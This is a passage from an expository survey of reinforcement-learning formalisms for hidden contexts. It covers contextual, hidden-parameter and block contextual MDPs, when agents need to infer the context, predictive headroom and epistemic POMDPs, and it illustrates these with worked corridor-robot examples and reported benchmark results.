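$$\mathcal{M}(c) = (S, A, p^c, r^c, \pi_0^c).$$

The states $S$ and actions $A$ are the same in every instance, but the transition probabilities $p^c$, the rewards $r^c$ and the distribution of starting states $\pi_0^c$ may depend on the context. The environment chooses a context at the start of each episode in any way, including at random or adversarially. The definition is broader than the paper's analysis, which assumes that only the transition probabilities vary.

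The definition also does not specify whether the agent observes $c$. Hallak and colleagues call an observed context the simplest case, because an agent facing a few known contexts can learn a separate model for each. They concentrate on hidden contexts. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) assumes that the agent observes the context in full, while in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) the agent observes neither the context nor the state. An agent that observes the context can treat it as part of the state, which turns the whole family into one ordinary MDP, as *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) points out. If the context is hidden, the agent has to infer it and keep track of how uncertain that inference is.

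The hidden-parameter MDP is narrower and two years older. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) uses the example of an agent that swings bats of different weights and lengths. The reward function is the same for every bat, since the agent always wants to hit the ball. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a, \theta)$ depends on a short list of parameters $\theta$, which the environment draws from a fixed distribution for each new bat. The agent observes the state and knows when it has picked up a new bat, but not the bat's weight or length.

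A hidden parameter can be a single bit that changes what an action does, as well as a physical quantity like weight. In *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, Killian, Konidaris and colleagues (2017) built a small navigation task in which one hidden bit decides, among other things, whether the action "North" moves the agent up or down. The task is a two-dimensional version of the corridor example with swapped actions.

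### Adding images

The hidden-parameter block MDP, from Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues, replaces the observed state with images. The dynamics still depend on $\theta$, and the reward function is still the same in every instance. All instances also share one emission function $q(x \mid s)$, which satisfies the block assumption. The agent never receives $\theta$, but it does receive a label, such as "environment 3", that shows which recorded steps came from the same instance. The label contains no information about friction or mass, so the label of an unseen instance is useless until the agent has collected data there.

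Sodhani, Zhang and Pineau (2021), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Context-based Representations*, introduced the block contextual MDP, in which the context also determines what the agent observes:

$$\mathcal{M}(c) = \{R^c, T^c, S^c\}.$$

Here $S^c$ is the part of the full state that the agent receives in context $c$. The paper's example is Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Every task gives the agent a list of numbers of the same length, but the entries that hold the goal's position in one task may hold an object's position in another. As with the mirrored camera, the same observation means different things in different instances. The agent also receives a text description or number identifying its task, so Sodhani, Zhang and Pineau say the setting is not partially observable.

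Sodhani, Meier and colleagues (2021) used the same name for a different problem in *Block Contextual MDPs for Continual Learning*. They replaced $S^c$ with an observation space $O^c$, such as the set of possible camera images, and removed the description, so the context is hidden. It may also change without notice, though they assume that it changes smoothly. They describe the result as a special class of POMDPs. Readers therefore have to check which version of "block contextual MDP" a paper uses.

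| Family | Do observations vary? | Do dynamics vary? | Do rewards vary? | What the agent receives about the context | Can the context change during an episode? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual MDP, hidden context | No, the agent sees the state | Yes | Yes | Nothing | No |
| Contextual MDP, observed context | No, the agent sees the state | Yes | Yes | The parameter itself | No |
| Hidden-parameter MDP | No, the agent sees the state | Yes | No | A signal when a new instance begins | No |
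| Hidden-parameter block MDP | No, one emission function | Yes | No | An environment label | No |
| Block contextual MDP, multi-task version | Yes | Yes | Yes | A text description or task number | No |
| Block contextual MDP, continual version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing | Yes, smoothly |

The block contextual MDP is the most general of the four. Holding its rewards and observations constant gives a hidden-parameter block MDP, and holding its rewards and dynamics constant gives a family whose environments differ only in their images. *NASimJax* (2026), which trains agents to probe computer networks for weaknesses, uses a still more general model, a "contextual POMDP". Its context sets the dynamics, rewards, observations and starting states, and an observation may not reveal the state even when the context is known.

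### What an image reveals in one instance and in the whole family

The word "block" promises that an observation reveals the latent state. In a family, this promise can mean three things:

1. An image reveals the state to an agent that already knows the context.
2. An image reveals the state to an agent that does not know the context.
3. An image reveals both the state and the context.

Each condition is stronger than the one before. The mirrored camera satisfies only the first, because a dot in place 4 means cell 4 or cell 2 depending on the camera. A family of corridors with different floors or wiring satisfies only the first two, because every image shows the robot's cell but none shows how the floor or the buttons behave.

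The family as a whole is a block MDP only under the third condition. We can treat the pair $(s, c)$ as the latent state of one large environment. If two contexts can produce the same image, two different pairs share an observation and the blocks overlap. The large environment is then a POMDP, even though each instance in it is a block MDP.

Suppose 10% of presses fail on a dry floor and 60% fail on a wet one, and the two floors are equally common. The robot receives an image of cell 3 and presses A under standard wiring. If this is its first press, it moves with probability 0.65. If it has pressed once before and the press worked, the probability is about 0.75, because the floor is now more likely to be dry. If the earlier press failed, the probability is about 0.47. The image is the same in all three cases. Earlier presses would not change the prediction within either corridor alone, but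 they do across the family, so an image is no longer a Markov state.

This POMDP is easier than most. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris note that a hidden-parameter MDP becomes an ordinary MDP once the parameter is known, and that the hidden part never changes during a task. Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *MATE*, make use of the second fact. Let $x_i = (s_{i-1}, a_{i-1}, r_{i-1}, s_i)$ be the $i$-th recorded transition. If the starting state gives no information about the context, the probability of each context after $t$ transitions satisfies

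$$p(c \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) \;\propto\; p(c) \prod_{i=1}^{t} p(s_i, r_{i-1} \mid s_{i-1}, a_{i-1}, c).$$

The best action depends only on the current state and the probabilities of the possible contexts. These probabilities are computed by multiplying one factor per transition, so the order of the transitions doesn't matter. On the slippery floor, the robot needs to remember only how many presses worked and how many failed. Hwang and colleagues therefore build an agent whose memory is a sum with one term per transition.

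The formula needs a distribution $p(c)$ over contexts, which Hallak and colleagues deliberately do not assume. If an adversary picks the wiring, the robot has no prior probabilities to use. Theorists call the problem a latent MDP when there are finitely many contexts and the environment draws them at random.

The formula also uses states, but the agent in a block contextual MDP receives images. Under the second condition, one decoder recovers the states from the images in every instance. With the mirrored camera, the robot must infer its cell and the camera's orientation together, because its estimate of each depends on the other.

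A hidden context is a different problem from a hidden state. Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues tested hidden state by showing the previous image instead of the current one with probability 0.1. A robot that has just moved to cell 4 may then still receive an image of cell 3, and even if it knew the wiring, it couldn't tell whether the image was out of date. Their method still outperformed the methods they compared it with, though its performance fell as repeats became more common. This result concerns the first condition and is not evidence of how well an agent copes with friction it can't see.

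### Hidden contexts that the camera can see

In the experiments on these families, some of the "hidden" parameters are in plain view. Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues varied one parameter in each of five simulated tasks. Their multi-task agents received camera images, while the agents in their meta-reinforcement learning experiments received numerical states. The table shows which parameters a camera image would reveal:

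| Task | What varies | Does one image show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run | Size of the torso | Yes |
| Walker, run | Size of the left foot | Yes |
| Finger, spin | Size of the finger | Yes |
| Walker, run | Friction with the ground | No |
| Cartpole, swing up | Mass of the pole | Not the mass itself |

The agent is not told the length of the Cheetah's torso, but it can see it in images. The paper includes images of Cheetahs with visibly different torsos. The Cheetah family thus satisfies the third condition, at least when the torso is in view and a stack of images supplies the velocities.

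Varying torso length also fits the paper's definition badly. The definition has one emission function $q(x \mid s)$ for the whole family, but a long torso and a short one in the same pose produce different images. One fix is to let the emission function depend on $\theta$, which gives a block contextual MDP. The other is to include torso length in the latent state. The emission function is then the same across the family, but so are the dynamics, because the state already contains the information in $\theta$. This makes the family an ordinary block MDP in which one state variable never changes.

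This affects what a test on Cheetah can show. An agent that does well with a new torso may have inferred its length from how the body moves or read it from the image. If the new length is outside the training range, both the images and the dynamics are new. New friction leaves each pose looking as it did in training, so a failure there is more likely to come from the dynamics. Sodhani, Meier and colleagues used a similar set, in which three of the four families with varying dynamics changed the size of a body part and one changed friction.

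Friction is sometimes partly visible. Sodhani, Meier and colleagues give the example of driving on a wet street, where the driver sees the road but not the friction coefficient. The road does look wet, however, and the driver can use that as a cue to slow down. The cue is useful while the road's appearance matches its friction, but it can fail, like the wall colour that happened to go with the swapped wires, because a road that looks dry may be covered in clear ice.

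Before the first press, nothing indicates whether the buttons are swapped. Even afterwards, two images that show the robot moving right are not enough to tell without a record of which button it pressed.

Contexts that change only the reward can be even harder to detect. In one task that Sodhani, Meier and colleagues used, the Cheetah must run at a target speed that differs between instances. Neither the images nor the body's movements depend on the target, so an agent can learn about it only from the rewards. Their agent receives these as part of its recent history. An agent that got no rewards during the test could not adapt to the target, even if it could remember its full history.

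Biedenkapp gives a minimal example of this. The context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If both contexts are equally likely, every policy that ignores the past earns 0.5 per step on average. Biedenkapp concludes that the agent can't work out the best action, which is true for an agent that has no memory or acts only once. But an agent that sees and remembers its rewards knows the context after one step and can earn 1 on every later step.

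### CARE, where a text description supplies the context

The method that Sodhani, Zhang and Pineau proposed along with the block contextual MDP does not have to infer anything. CARE (Contextual Attention-based Representation learning) receives a sentence that describes the task, such as "Open a drawer". The difficulty it addresses is that training one network on many tasks can hurt, because an update that helps with one task may undo what the network learned for another. CARE uses the description to decide which parts of the network a task should share with others:

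1. RoBERTa, a language model trained beforehand on ordinary text, turns the description into 768 numbers. A small network compresses these into a context code $u$. RoBERTa itself does not change during training.
2. Several encoders each turn the current state into a code, $z_1, \dots, z_k$.
3. The method compares each code with $u$ and gives more weight to those that match it better:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(z_j \cdot u)}{\sum_i \exp(z_i \cdot u)}.$$

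4. The weighted sum $\sum_j \alpha_j z_j$ passes through another small network. The policy receives the result together with $u$.

Ideally, one encoder would specialise in drawers, for example, and another in opening things, so the tasks "open a drawer" and "close a drawer" would share the first encoder but not the second. Nobody labels the objects or skills in advance.

The agents trained on suites of 10 and 50 Meta-World tasks, with two million steps per task and ten random seeds. The table shows their success rates on these training tasks.

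| Method | 10 tasks | 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAC trained on all tasks together | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Soft Modularization, an earlier multi-task method | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Several encoders, no description | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| One encoder with the description | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| CARE | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| A separate SAC agent for each task | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Removing the description lowered performance more than removing the extra encoders did. However, the only statistically significant difference in these ablations was between CARE and the version without descriptions on 50 tasks.

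The test closest to transfer used eight training tasks and two unseen ones, opening a drawer and opening a window. Training had included closing a drawer, closing a window and opening a door, so the new descriptions recombined familiar words. CARE succeeded 30% of the time, and FiLM, another way of feeding the description into the encoder, succeeded 20% of the time. The standard errors were 7 to 8 points each, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The other two methods compared could not use a description, as the paper acknowledges.

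Sodhani, Zhang and Pineau acknowledge that such scores are fragile. They report the highest average score reached at any point in training, so testing an agent more often raises its score without improving the agent. One standard method succeeded 61% of the time across their ten seeds, whereas earlier work had reported 88% from a single seed.

Later experiments support this caution. *Projected Task-Specific Layers for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2023) could not reproduce CARE's results with the published code and settings, even with 10 or 20 seeds. *PaCo* (2022) reran CARE on a newer version of Meta-World and removed a step that rescaled the rewards, which improved results. CARE then reached 86.6% on ten tasks with fixed goals, and SAC trained on all tasks together reached 84.5%. On 50 tasks with random goals, the two scored 50.8% and 49.3%. Most of CARE's original lead over plain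 SAC disappeared, which suggests that much of the lead came from the training setup.

Other methods have since outperformed it. On the 50 tasks with random goals, PaCo reached 57.3%, and MOORE, from *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Mixture of Orthogonal Experts* (2023), reached 72.9%. *Meta-World+* (2025), a standardised version of the benchmark, roughly reproduced both published results.

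CARE's results therefore provide little evidence about hidden contexts, even if its scores are accurate. A description identifies the task, although "Open a drawer" does not reveal how stiff the drawer is. Hwang and colleagues used ten Meta-World tasks without descriptions, so their agent had to infer the task from its own experience. With its summed memory, the agent earned higher returns than agents with a Transformer or a recurrent network. The comparison used three seeds and covered only the training tasks. The task in Meta-World is thus a hidden context only when the agent is not given the description.

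### Contexts that change, and contexts the agent causes

All four original definitions assume that the environment sets the context, which then stays fixed. Biedenkapp objects to this assumption in a position paper without experiments and sorts contexts into two kinds. Allogenic contexts, such as gravity, the length of a robot's limbs and the placement of walls, come from the environment, and the agent can't influence them. They mostly stay constant but may occasionally change abruptly. Autogenic contexts, such as battery charge or motor wear, arise from the agent's own behaviour and tend to drift gradually.

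The proposal is easier to test if we write down how a context might change. Let $u$ now be the probability of the next context:

$$P(s', c' \mid s, c, a) = p(s' \mid s, a, c)\; u(c' \mid c, s, a).$$

In the original definitions, $c'$ always equals $c$. When the context can change, $u$ depends only on $c$ if the context is allogenic, and also on the state or the action if it is autogenic.

Biedenkapp's example of an allogenic jump is a robot that steps off a paved footpath onto grass to let a pedestrian pass, which abruptly changes the friction under its feet in the middle of an episode. But the friction changes because the robot moved, so by the formula above this context is autogenic. The static definitions can still handle this case if we define the context as a pair of numbers, the friction of the path and the friction of the grass. This pair stays constant, and the robot can't affect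 it. The robot's position, which the camera shows, determines which friction applies.

They cannot handle the battery in the same way, because its charge depends on everything the robot has done so far. Charge has to be part of the latent state. If the robot has a gauge, its observations reveal the charge and the block structure still holds. Without a gauge, the charge is a hidden variable that changes, and the simplification that Doshi-Velez and Konidaris relied on no longer applies.

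The continual version of the block contextual MDP lets the context change over time. Sodhani, Meier and colleagues consider only changes that happen whatever the agent does, like snow on a road, and exclude those the agent causes, like a cleaning robot tripping over the carpet. They also assume that the context changes smoothly, which may not suit the changes they consider. If Biedenkapp is right, smooth change is typical when the agent causes it, while changes that happen regardless of the agent are prone to sudden jumps.

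The cause of a change doesn't reliably indicate its speed. Biedenkapp lists limb failure as autogenic, but a leg can break in an instant, and rain can wet a road slowly. A method may therefore need to account separately for whether the agent causes a change and how fast it happens.

Biedenkapp also concedes in an appendix that the classification depends on the point of view. Other robots in a warehouse are allogenic context if they follow a fixed plan and autogenic if they react to the agent's actions. A context also need not be physical. For example, a self-driving car that leaves Germany, where motorways have no general speed limit, must obey a new rule as soon as it crosses the border.

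Once a context can change, the order of the agent's experiences matters. In the earlier corridor, whose floor is equally likely to be dry or wet, suppose that one press worked and one failed. If the floor never changes, the probability that it is dry is 0.27 in either order. If the floor switches between dry and wet with probability 0.2 after each press, the probability that it is now dry is 0.33 when the failure came last and 0.48 when the success did. A memory that only adds up transitions, like the one Hwang and colleagues use, represents these two histories identically unless each transition includes the time it happened.

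## When an agent needs to know the hidden context

Slippery floors and swapped wires are both hidden contexts, but only swapped wires change which button a robot should press. Whether an agent has to infer a hidden context therefore depends on how much reward it loses by ignoring the context.

### Overlapping and non-overlapping contexts

Benad and colleagues turn this loss into a definition. Let $J_c(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$, rescaled so that 0 and 1 stand for a fixed low and high return on the task, and let $\pi^*_c$ be the best policy for $c$. The contexts are non-overlapping if there is some $\epsilon > 0$ such that every policy $\pi$ that sees only the current state satisfies

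$$\max_{c}\big(J_c(\pi^*_c) - J_c(\pi)\big) \ge \epsilon.$$

Every memoryless policy then falls short of the best return by at least $\epsilon$ in some context. If there is no such $\epsilon$, the contexts overlap, and a single memoryless policy can get arbitrarily close to the best return in each of them.

The table shows how many presses the robot needs to get from cell 3 to the goal in cell 5 when the corridor floor is dry and the wires are swapped half the time.

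| Robot | Standard wiring | Swapped wiring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the wiring | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Has memory | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Always presses A | 2 | Never arrives | No finite average |
| Presses at random | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The robot with memory starts by pressing A. If it lands in cell 4, it presses A again. If it lands in cell 2, the wires must be swapped, and it presses B three times.

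Pressing at random looks foolish, but no policy without memory has a lower average. Let $r_i$ be the probability of pressing B in cell $i$ divided by the probability of pressing A there. Under standard wiring, the expected number of presses is

$$2 + 2r_3 + 2r_4 + 2r_2r_3 + 2r_3r_4 + r_1r_2r_3 + 2r_2r_3r_4 + r_1r_2r_3r_4.$$

Swapping the wires replaces each ratio with its inverse. Since $x + 1/x$ is never less than 2, the average over the two wirings is lowest when every ratio is 1, which gives 14 presses. Memory therefore saves 11 presses, and being told the wiring saves only one more. Knowing the wiring would matter much more if mistakes were permanent. If cell 2 were a pit that ended the episode, memory would be useless, and a robot that didn't know the wiring would reach the goal only half the time.

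An image is sometimes enough to identify the wiring. A robot that starts in cell 3, presses A and sees cell 2 could tell from that image alone that the wires are swapped. But it has to pass through cell 3 again to reach the goal, and an image of cell 3 is consistent with both wirings.

If only the floor varies, pressing A is best on every floor, so the contexts overlap perfectly. When 60% of presses fail, the robot needs 5 presses on average instead of 2, but knowing the failure rate in advance would not reduce that number.

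Most families lie in between, and nearly all of them would count as non-overlapping under a strict reading of the definition. If the ideal push on a cart changes even slightly with the cart's mass, no single policy is best for two masses, and a tiny $\epsilon$ satisfies the condition. The size of $\epsilon$ is what matters in practice. Benad and colleagues call the definition conceptual and label their tasks partly by experiment.

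The idea appeared earlier in work on goals by Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues (2023). In *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, they consider an agent that must enter a circle whose position depends on the context. If the possible circles share a region, an agent that ignores the context can walk directly there and lose little return. If they don't, it has to visit them one after another, and its return can be arbitrarily worse than that of an agent that knows which circle is the goal.

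### What happens when the motors are reversed

Benad and colleagues' Actuator Inversion Benchmark applies the same contrast to simulated robots. Each of its standard tasks has two hidden parameters. In eight of these tasks, one parameter is physical, such as the length of a leg or pole, and the other reverses or swaps motor commands. The overlapping tasks vary only physical quantities, such as gravity and motor strength. In another task, based on a differential equation, the right direction of action changes across a continuous range of contexts.

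The comparison includes agents that receive the context and agents that do not. One agent without the context has no memory and uses domain randomisation, which means training a single policy on many varied instances without telling it which is which. Another, Amago, is recurrent, so its network carries information from step to step. The table shows average scores, scaled by each task's return bounds, for training contexts and unseen ones.

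| Agent | Overlapping tasks | Non-overlapping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No context, no memory | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| No context, recurrent | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| True context added to the state | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| True context generates some network weights | 0.75 | 0.77 |

On the overlapping tasks, adding the true context to the state brought no gain over ignoring it. On the others, the memoryless agent fell far behind, while the recurrent agent nearly matched an agent that received the context. Amago also differs from the memoryless agent in its learning algorithm and has many more parameters, so the comparison does not isolate memory. But those differences were worth at most 0.02 on the overlapping tasks, which makes memory the likely reason for the gap of 0.32 on the others. (DMA\*-SH, the paper's own method for inferring the context, scored 0.80 there.)

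This evidence is a little weaker because Benad and colleagues chose the labels partly by looking at how agents without the context behaved, so the low score of 0.41 is partly built into the grouping. They also give a proof for reversed motors. Running a policy with reversed motors is the same as running its mirror image, which always takes the opposite action, with normal motors. If a policy and its mirror image can't both make progress, the policy's average over the two modes must be low. In the corridor, always pressing A earns the reward, but its mirror image, always pressing B, earns nothing. The proof covers only policies without memory, and the recurrent agent's score shows why that restriction matters.

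### When supplying the true context helps or hurts

Benjamins and colleagues prove that a policy optimal in every context is guaranteed to exist only if it receives the context as an input. For two contexts, either one policy is optimal in both or there is a conflict state, reachable in both, where the best actions differ. With hidden wiring, cell 3 is a conflict state. The theorem compares policies that receive only the state with policies that also receive the context, but it doesn't quantify how much worse the state-only policies perform.

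To measure the loss, they trained one agent on CartPole with 64 pole lengths, without telling it the length, and a specialist for each length. The single agent scored at least 30 points lower than the specialists and completed about 40% fewer episodes. The missing context could explain this gap, but one network may also struggle to learn 64 tasks even if it is told which one it faces. Beukman and colleagues point to earlier work in which standard agents without the context generalised well on CartPole, which suggests that training difficulty explains at least part of the gap.

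Benjamins and colleagues also compared agents that received the context with agents that didn't, and the results were mixed:

- On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, they varied the viscosity of the surrounding medium. Agents that received the context learned faster, reached higher returns and failed less often in testing.
- On Pendulum, they varied the length. Average returns showed no meaningful difference, and the agent without the context did far better on some lengths. With all the context features added to the state, some training runs failed to learn anything useful.
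- When gravity and pole length varied together, the agent without the context did much better. They suspect that the two effects cancel out, so that one policy works for many combinations.
- On generated levels of Super Mario, both agents did equally well in training, but the agent that received the context got further in new levels.

The Walker result is consistent with the benchmark of Benad and colleagues, where domain randomisation was enough on Walker. They varied gravity and motor strength rather than viscosity, so an agent with the same body can need to know the context when one parameter varies but not when another does.

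An extra input can hurt because the agent has to learn how to use it. In a separate experiment, Benjamins and colleagues tuned learning rates and similar settings automatically, and found good settings more often when the context was hidden. Beukman and colleagues varied only the pole length in CartPole, but added irrelevant numbers to the context that were always 1 in training and 0 in testing. One such number did little harm, but with more of them, agents that simply added the context to the state lost much of their performance. An architecture that used the context to generate the weights of a small part of the network, as in the last row of the table above, still worked well with 100 irrelevant numbers. So when an agent does worse with the context, the cause may be how the network receives it.

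### Predictive headroom

Many methods infer a hidden context by learning to predict what happens next. They can gain from this only if the context adds something to the prediction. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, measure how much it could add. Suppose an agent has collected data by some fixed rule, and let $d$ be the resulting distribution of contexts $\theta$, states $s$ and actions $a$. The best prediction without the context averages the possible transition functions, weighted by how likely each context is given the current state and action:

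$$\bar T_d(s' \mid s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim d(\theta \mid s,a)}\big[T_\theta(s' \mid s,a)\big].$$

The predictive headroom is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true transition function and this mixture:

$$I_d(\theta; s' \mid s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{d}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T_\theta(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\big\|\,\bar T_d(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\Big].$$

Headroom is the information that the context carries about the next state, beyond what the current state and action reveal. It is measured in nats, and one fair coin flip carries about 0.69 nats. In the corridor, the first press from cell 3 has a headroom of 0.69 nats when the wiring is hidden, because knowing the wiring determines where the robot goes. If instead the floor's failure rate is equally likely to be 10% or 60% of presses, that press has a headroom of only 0.15 nats.

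Smirnov and colleagues measured headroom in three simulated environments, using 5,000 episodes of random actions in each. In Wind, a hidden wind pushes an agent across a small grid. In Resistance, actions on the same grid fail with a hidden probability. In Attractor, one of four hidden corners pulls on a moving point whose position and velocity the agent can see.

They computed three numbers for each. The first compares the contexts' transition functions at a fixed reference set of states and actions, weighting each context by how often the environment draws it. The second uses the same weights but only the states and actions in the data. The third, the headroom, also accounts for what each visited state reveals about the context.

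| Environment | Reference states | Visited states | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

Headroom is low in all three, for different reasons. In Resistance, the transition functions differ little. For example, four of the seven actions do nothing in an empty grid, so it makes no difference whether they fail. In Wind, the transition functions differ a lot, but the agent drifts downwind, so its position shows which way the wind blows. The downwind wall also stops the drift, so different wind strengths have similar effects once the agent reaches it. In Attractor, the point's position and velocity show where the pull comes from.

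Resetting the agent to a random position and direction at regular intervals, without changing the wind, tested whether evidence builds up in the state. Headroom rose from 0.078 to 0.411 with a reset every 10 steps, and to 0.723 with one every 2 steps. In Attractor, resetting only the position raised headroom from 0.112 to just 0.143, because the velocity still reflected the pull. Resetting the velocity as well raised it to 0.473. The resets also changed which states the agent visited, so these results don't isolate the effect of accumulated evidence.

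A benchmark can therefore randomise its physics widely and still be a poor test of context inference. If a method with a context encoder does no better than one without, the encoder may be bad, or it may have had almost nothing to add. Smirnov and colleagues recommend reporting the headroom alongside the range of randomised parameters. They mention CARL, a library by Benjamins and colleagues, as an example of randomised dynamics but did not measure its headroom. Their measurements also use data from random actions. A trained agent visits different states, so its headroom has to be measured on its own data.

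### Useful for prediction, useless for control

Headroom concerns prediction, and Smirnov and colleagues did not train any policies. A context can matter for prediction without affecting which action is best. For example, the slippery floor has positive headroom, but knowing whether the floor is slippery never changes which button the robot should press.

An agent may also need to know the hidden context when the average headroom is tiny. Suppose a robot stands before two doors. One opens onto a long hallway to the goal, the other onto an equally long dead end, and hidden wiring determines which button opens which door. The robot presses one button and then walks for 99 steps in a hallway it can recognise. Given what the robot sees, only the first of its 100 transitions depends on the wiring, so the average headroom is $0.69/100$, or about 0.007. Yet that first press determines the whole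 reward. In the extreme case, the context changes only the reward, for example by moving the goal, and the headroom is zero.

Biedenkapp describes work by Ndir and colleagues that fits the context representation to the agent's current behaviour. The representation concentrates on factors that matter in the states the policy will visit, rather than everything that affects the dynamics. This should help when most of the predictable variation is irrelevant to the task, although Biedenkapp notes that the work covered only small simulations.

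### When nothing is hidden but the agent is still uncertain

So far, the agent has been uncertain because its observations leave something out. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that a similar problem arises even if every instance is fully observed. Suppose the robot's image now includes a wiring diagram on the corridor wall, drawn in a different style in each corridor. A robot trained in ten corridors can memorise ten diagrams, but it may misread the eleventh. If it does, and it has no memory and trusts its reading, it will keep pressing the wrong button for ever.

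Their argument has four steps:

1. The agent trains on a finite set of instances.
2. Many environments fit that experience equally well but behave differently in new instances. Given a prior distribution over environments $M$, the training data $D$ determine a posterior $P(M \mid D)$, which says how plausible each remains.
3. During a test episode, one of these environments is the real one, and the agent can't see which. If the prior is correct, the expected test return of a policy is its average over the posterior:

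$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big].$$

4. This average is the policy's return in a POMDP whose hidden state includes $M$. The best policy in a POMDP generally needs memory, and the best policy without memory may have to act at random.

Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP because the partial observability comes from the agent's limited knowledge, not from incomplete observations. Standard reinforcement learning looks for the best policy in the training instances. A fully observed MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and has no memory, so training does not reward the agent for having a fallback.

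The third step assumes a correct prior over all the ways that images might relate to rewards, and nobody can write one down. The conclusion also doesn't hold when one policy is best in every environment that remains plausible. The agent can then follow that policy and ignore its uncertainty, much as it can ignore the slippery floor.

#### Guessing the same picture again

The paper's main example turns image classification into a game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses which of ten types it is. After each wrong guess, it loses 1 point and tries again with the same picture. The episode ends when the agent guesses correctly or has made 20 guesses.

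Suppose that, after training, a new picture has a 0.64 probability of being a shirt and a 0.36 probability of being a coat, given the evidence. The table compares three strategies.

| Strategy | Expected number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 7.2 |
| Guess "shirt" with probability 4/7 and "coat" with 3/7 every time | 0.96 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat" if that was wrong | 0.36 |

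The last strategy is the best possible, but it needs memory. The random strategy is the best without memory, and its probabilities are proportional to the square roots of 0.64 and 0.36. If the game ended after one guess, always guessing "shirt" would be best, as in ordinary classification. The uncertainty changes the best strategy because the agent can try again.

Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN, a standard algorithm, on 10,000 such pictures. On new pictures, it either guessed right the first time or kept repeating the same wrong guess. An agent that guessed at random after its first mistake and one that worked by elimination both did better, although all three did equally well in training.

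#### How badly the usual policies can fail

A policy that is almost certainly optimal can still be a bad choice. Suppose an agent chooses at each step between an action that earns nothing and a risky one. There is a 99% chance that the agent is in an environment where the risky action earns 1 per step, and a 1% chance that it is in one where the action loses 199 per step. Always taking the risky action is the policy most likely to be optimal, but it loses 1 per step on average. Choosing between the two actions with equal probability loses half as much.

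The best memoryless policy may even avoid every action that is optimal in some environment. Suppose two environments are equally likely. One action earns 1 in the first and loses 2 in the second, another does the reverse, and a third always earns 0. An agent without memory should take the third action, although it is optimal in neither environment. An agent that remembers its rewards can instead try one of the risky actions once, losing half a point on average, and then earn 1 on every later step.

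An agent should act at random only where it is uncertain, so adding randomness everywhere is not a general solution either. Imagine a tree of left and right turns ten levels deep, with the goal at either the far left or the far right. The best memoryless policy chooses at random at the top and then keeps turning the same way, so it succeeds half the time. An agent that turns at random on every level succeeds once in 1,024 attempts.

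#### An ensemble that disagrees

Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, LEEP, uses disagreement between policies as a sign of uncertainty. It trains four policies with PPO, each on a different random sample of the training levels. A penalty helps keep each policy close to a combined policy, which takes the highest probability that any of the four assigns to each action and rescales these values to add up to 1. The combined policy is nearly deterministic where the four agree, and chooses at random among the actions they favour where they disagree. The combined policy has no memory, so it implements only part of what the theory recommends.

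The tests of LEEP used four Procgen games, chosen because earlier work had found large gaps between training and test performance on them. With 200 training levels and five seeds, LEEP beat PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it on BigFish. The PPO agent already had a bonus for acting randomly, so randomness alone doesn't explain the gain. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of the untrained policy, and LEEP avoided this. On Maze, removing the penalty from the ensemble, or averaging the four policies instead of taking the highest probability, gave better results than PPO but worse results than LEEP. The results support the argument, though four policies are a crude approximation to a posterior, and the experiments do not compare LEEP with an agent that has memory.

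*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) keeps the ensemble but changes what the agent does when its members disagree. The agent switches for several steps to a separate policy with memory, trained to visit as many different states as possible. The aim is to reach a state where the ensemble agrees again. In a maze, this could free an agent that would otherwise keep walking into the same wall. The method relies on exploration being safe, so it would be a bad response to uncertainty at the edge of a pit.

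#### Two sources of uncertainty

Benad and colleagues apply the term "epistemic POMDP" to agents that face a hidden context such as reversed motors. The mathematics is similar, since in both cases the agent acts without knowing which environment it is in, but the remedies differ. Training in more corridors would reduce the robot's uncertainty by teaching it to read wiring diagrams, but if there is no diagram, even a robot trained in a million corridors doesn't know the wiring before its first press.

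The two can also occur together. A robot that reads its diagram correctly 80% of the time should start with the button its reading suggests and switch if it moves the wrong way. This takes 2.4 presses on average, compared with 3 if it ignores the diagram and 2 if it always reads the diagram correctly.

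## When the hidden context can be identified from interaction

A robot with memory can find out how its buttons are wired by pressing one and watching where it goes. Methods that infer hidden contexts depend on such evidence, and Sodhani and colleagues turn this into an explicit assumption in their work on the continual version of the block contextual MDP. Suppose an agent takes $k$ steps in a new instance with context $c$, and let $x_i$ be its $i$-th transition, including the reward. The identifiability assumption is that some context encoder $\psi$, a network that estimates the context from recent interaction, satisfies

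$$d\big(\psi(x_1, \dots, x_k),\, c\big) \le \epsilon_c$$

for a fixed $k$ and a small error $\epsilon_c$.

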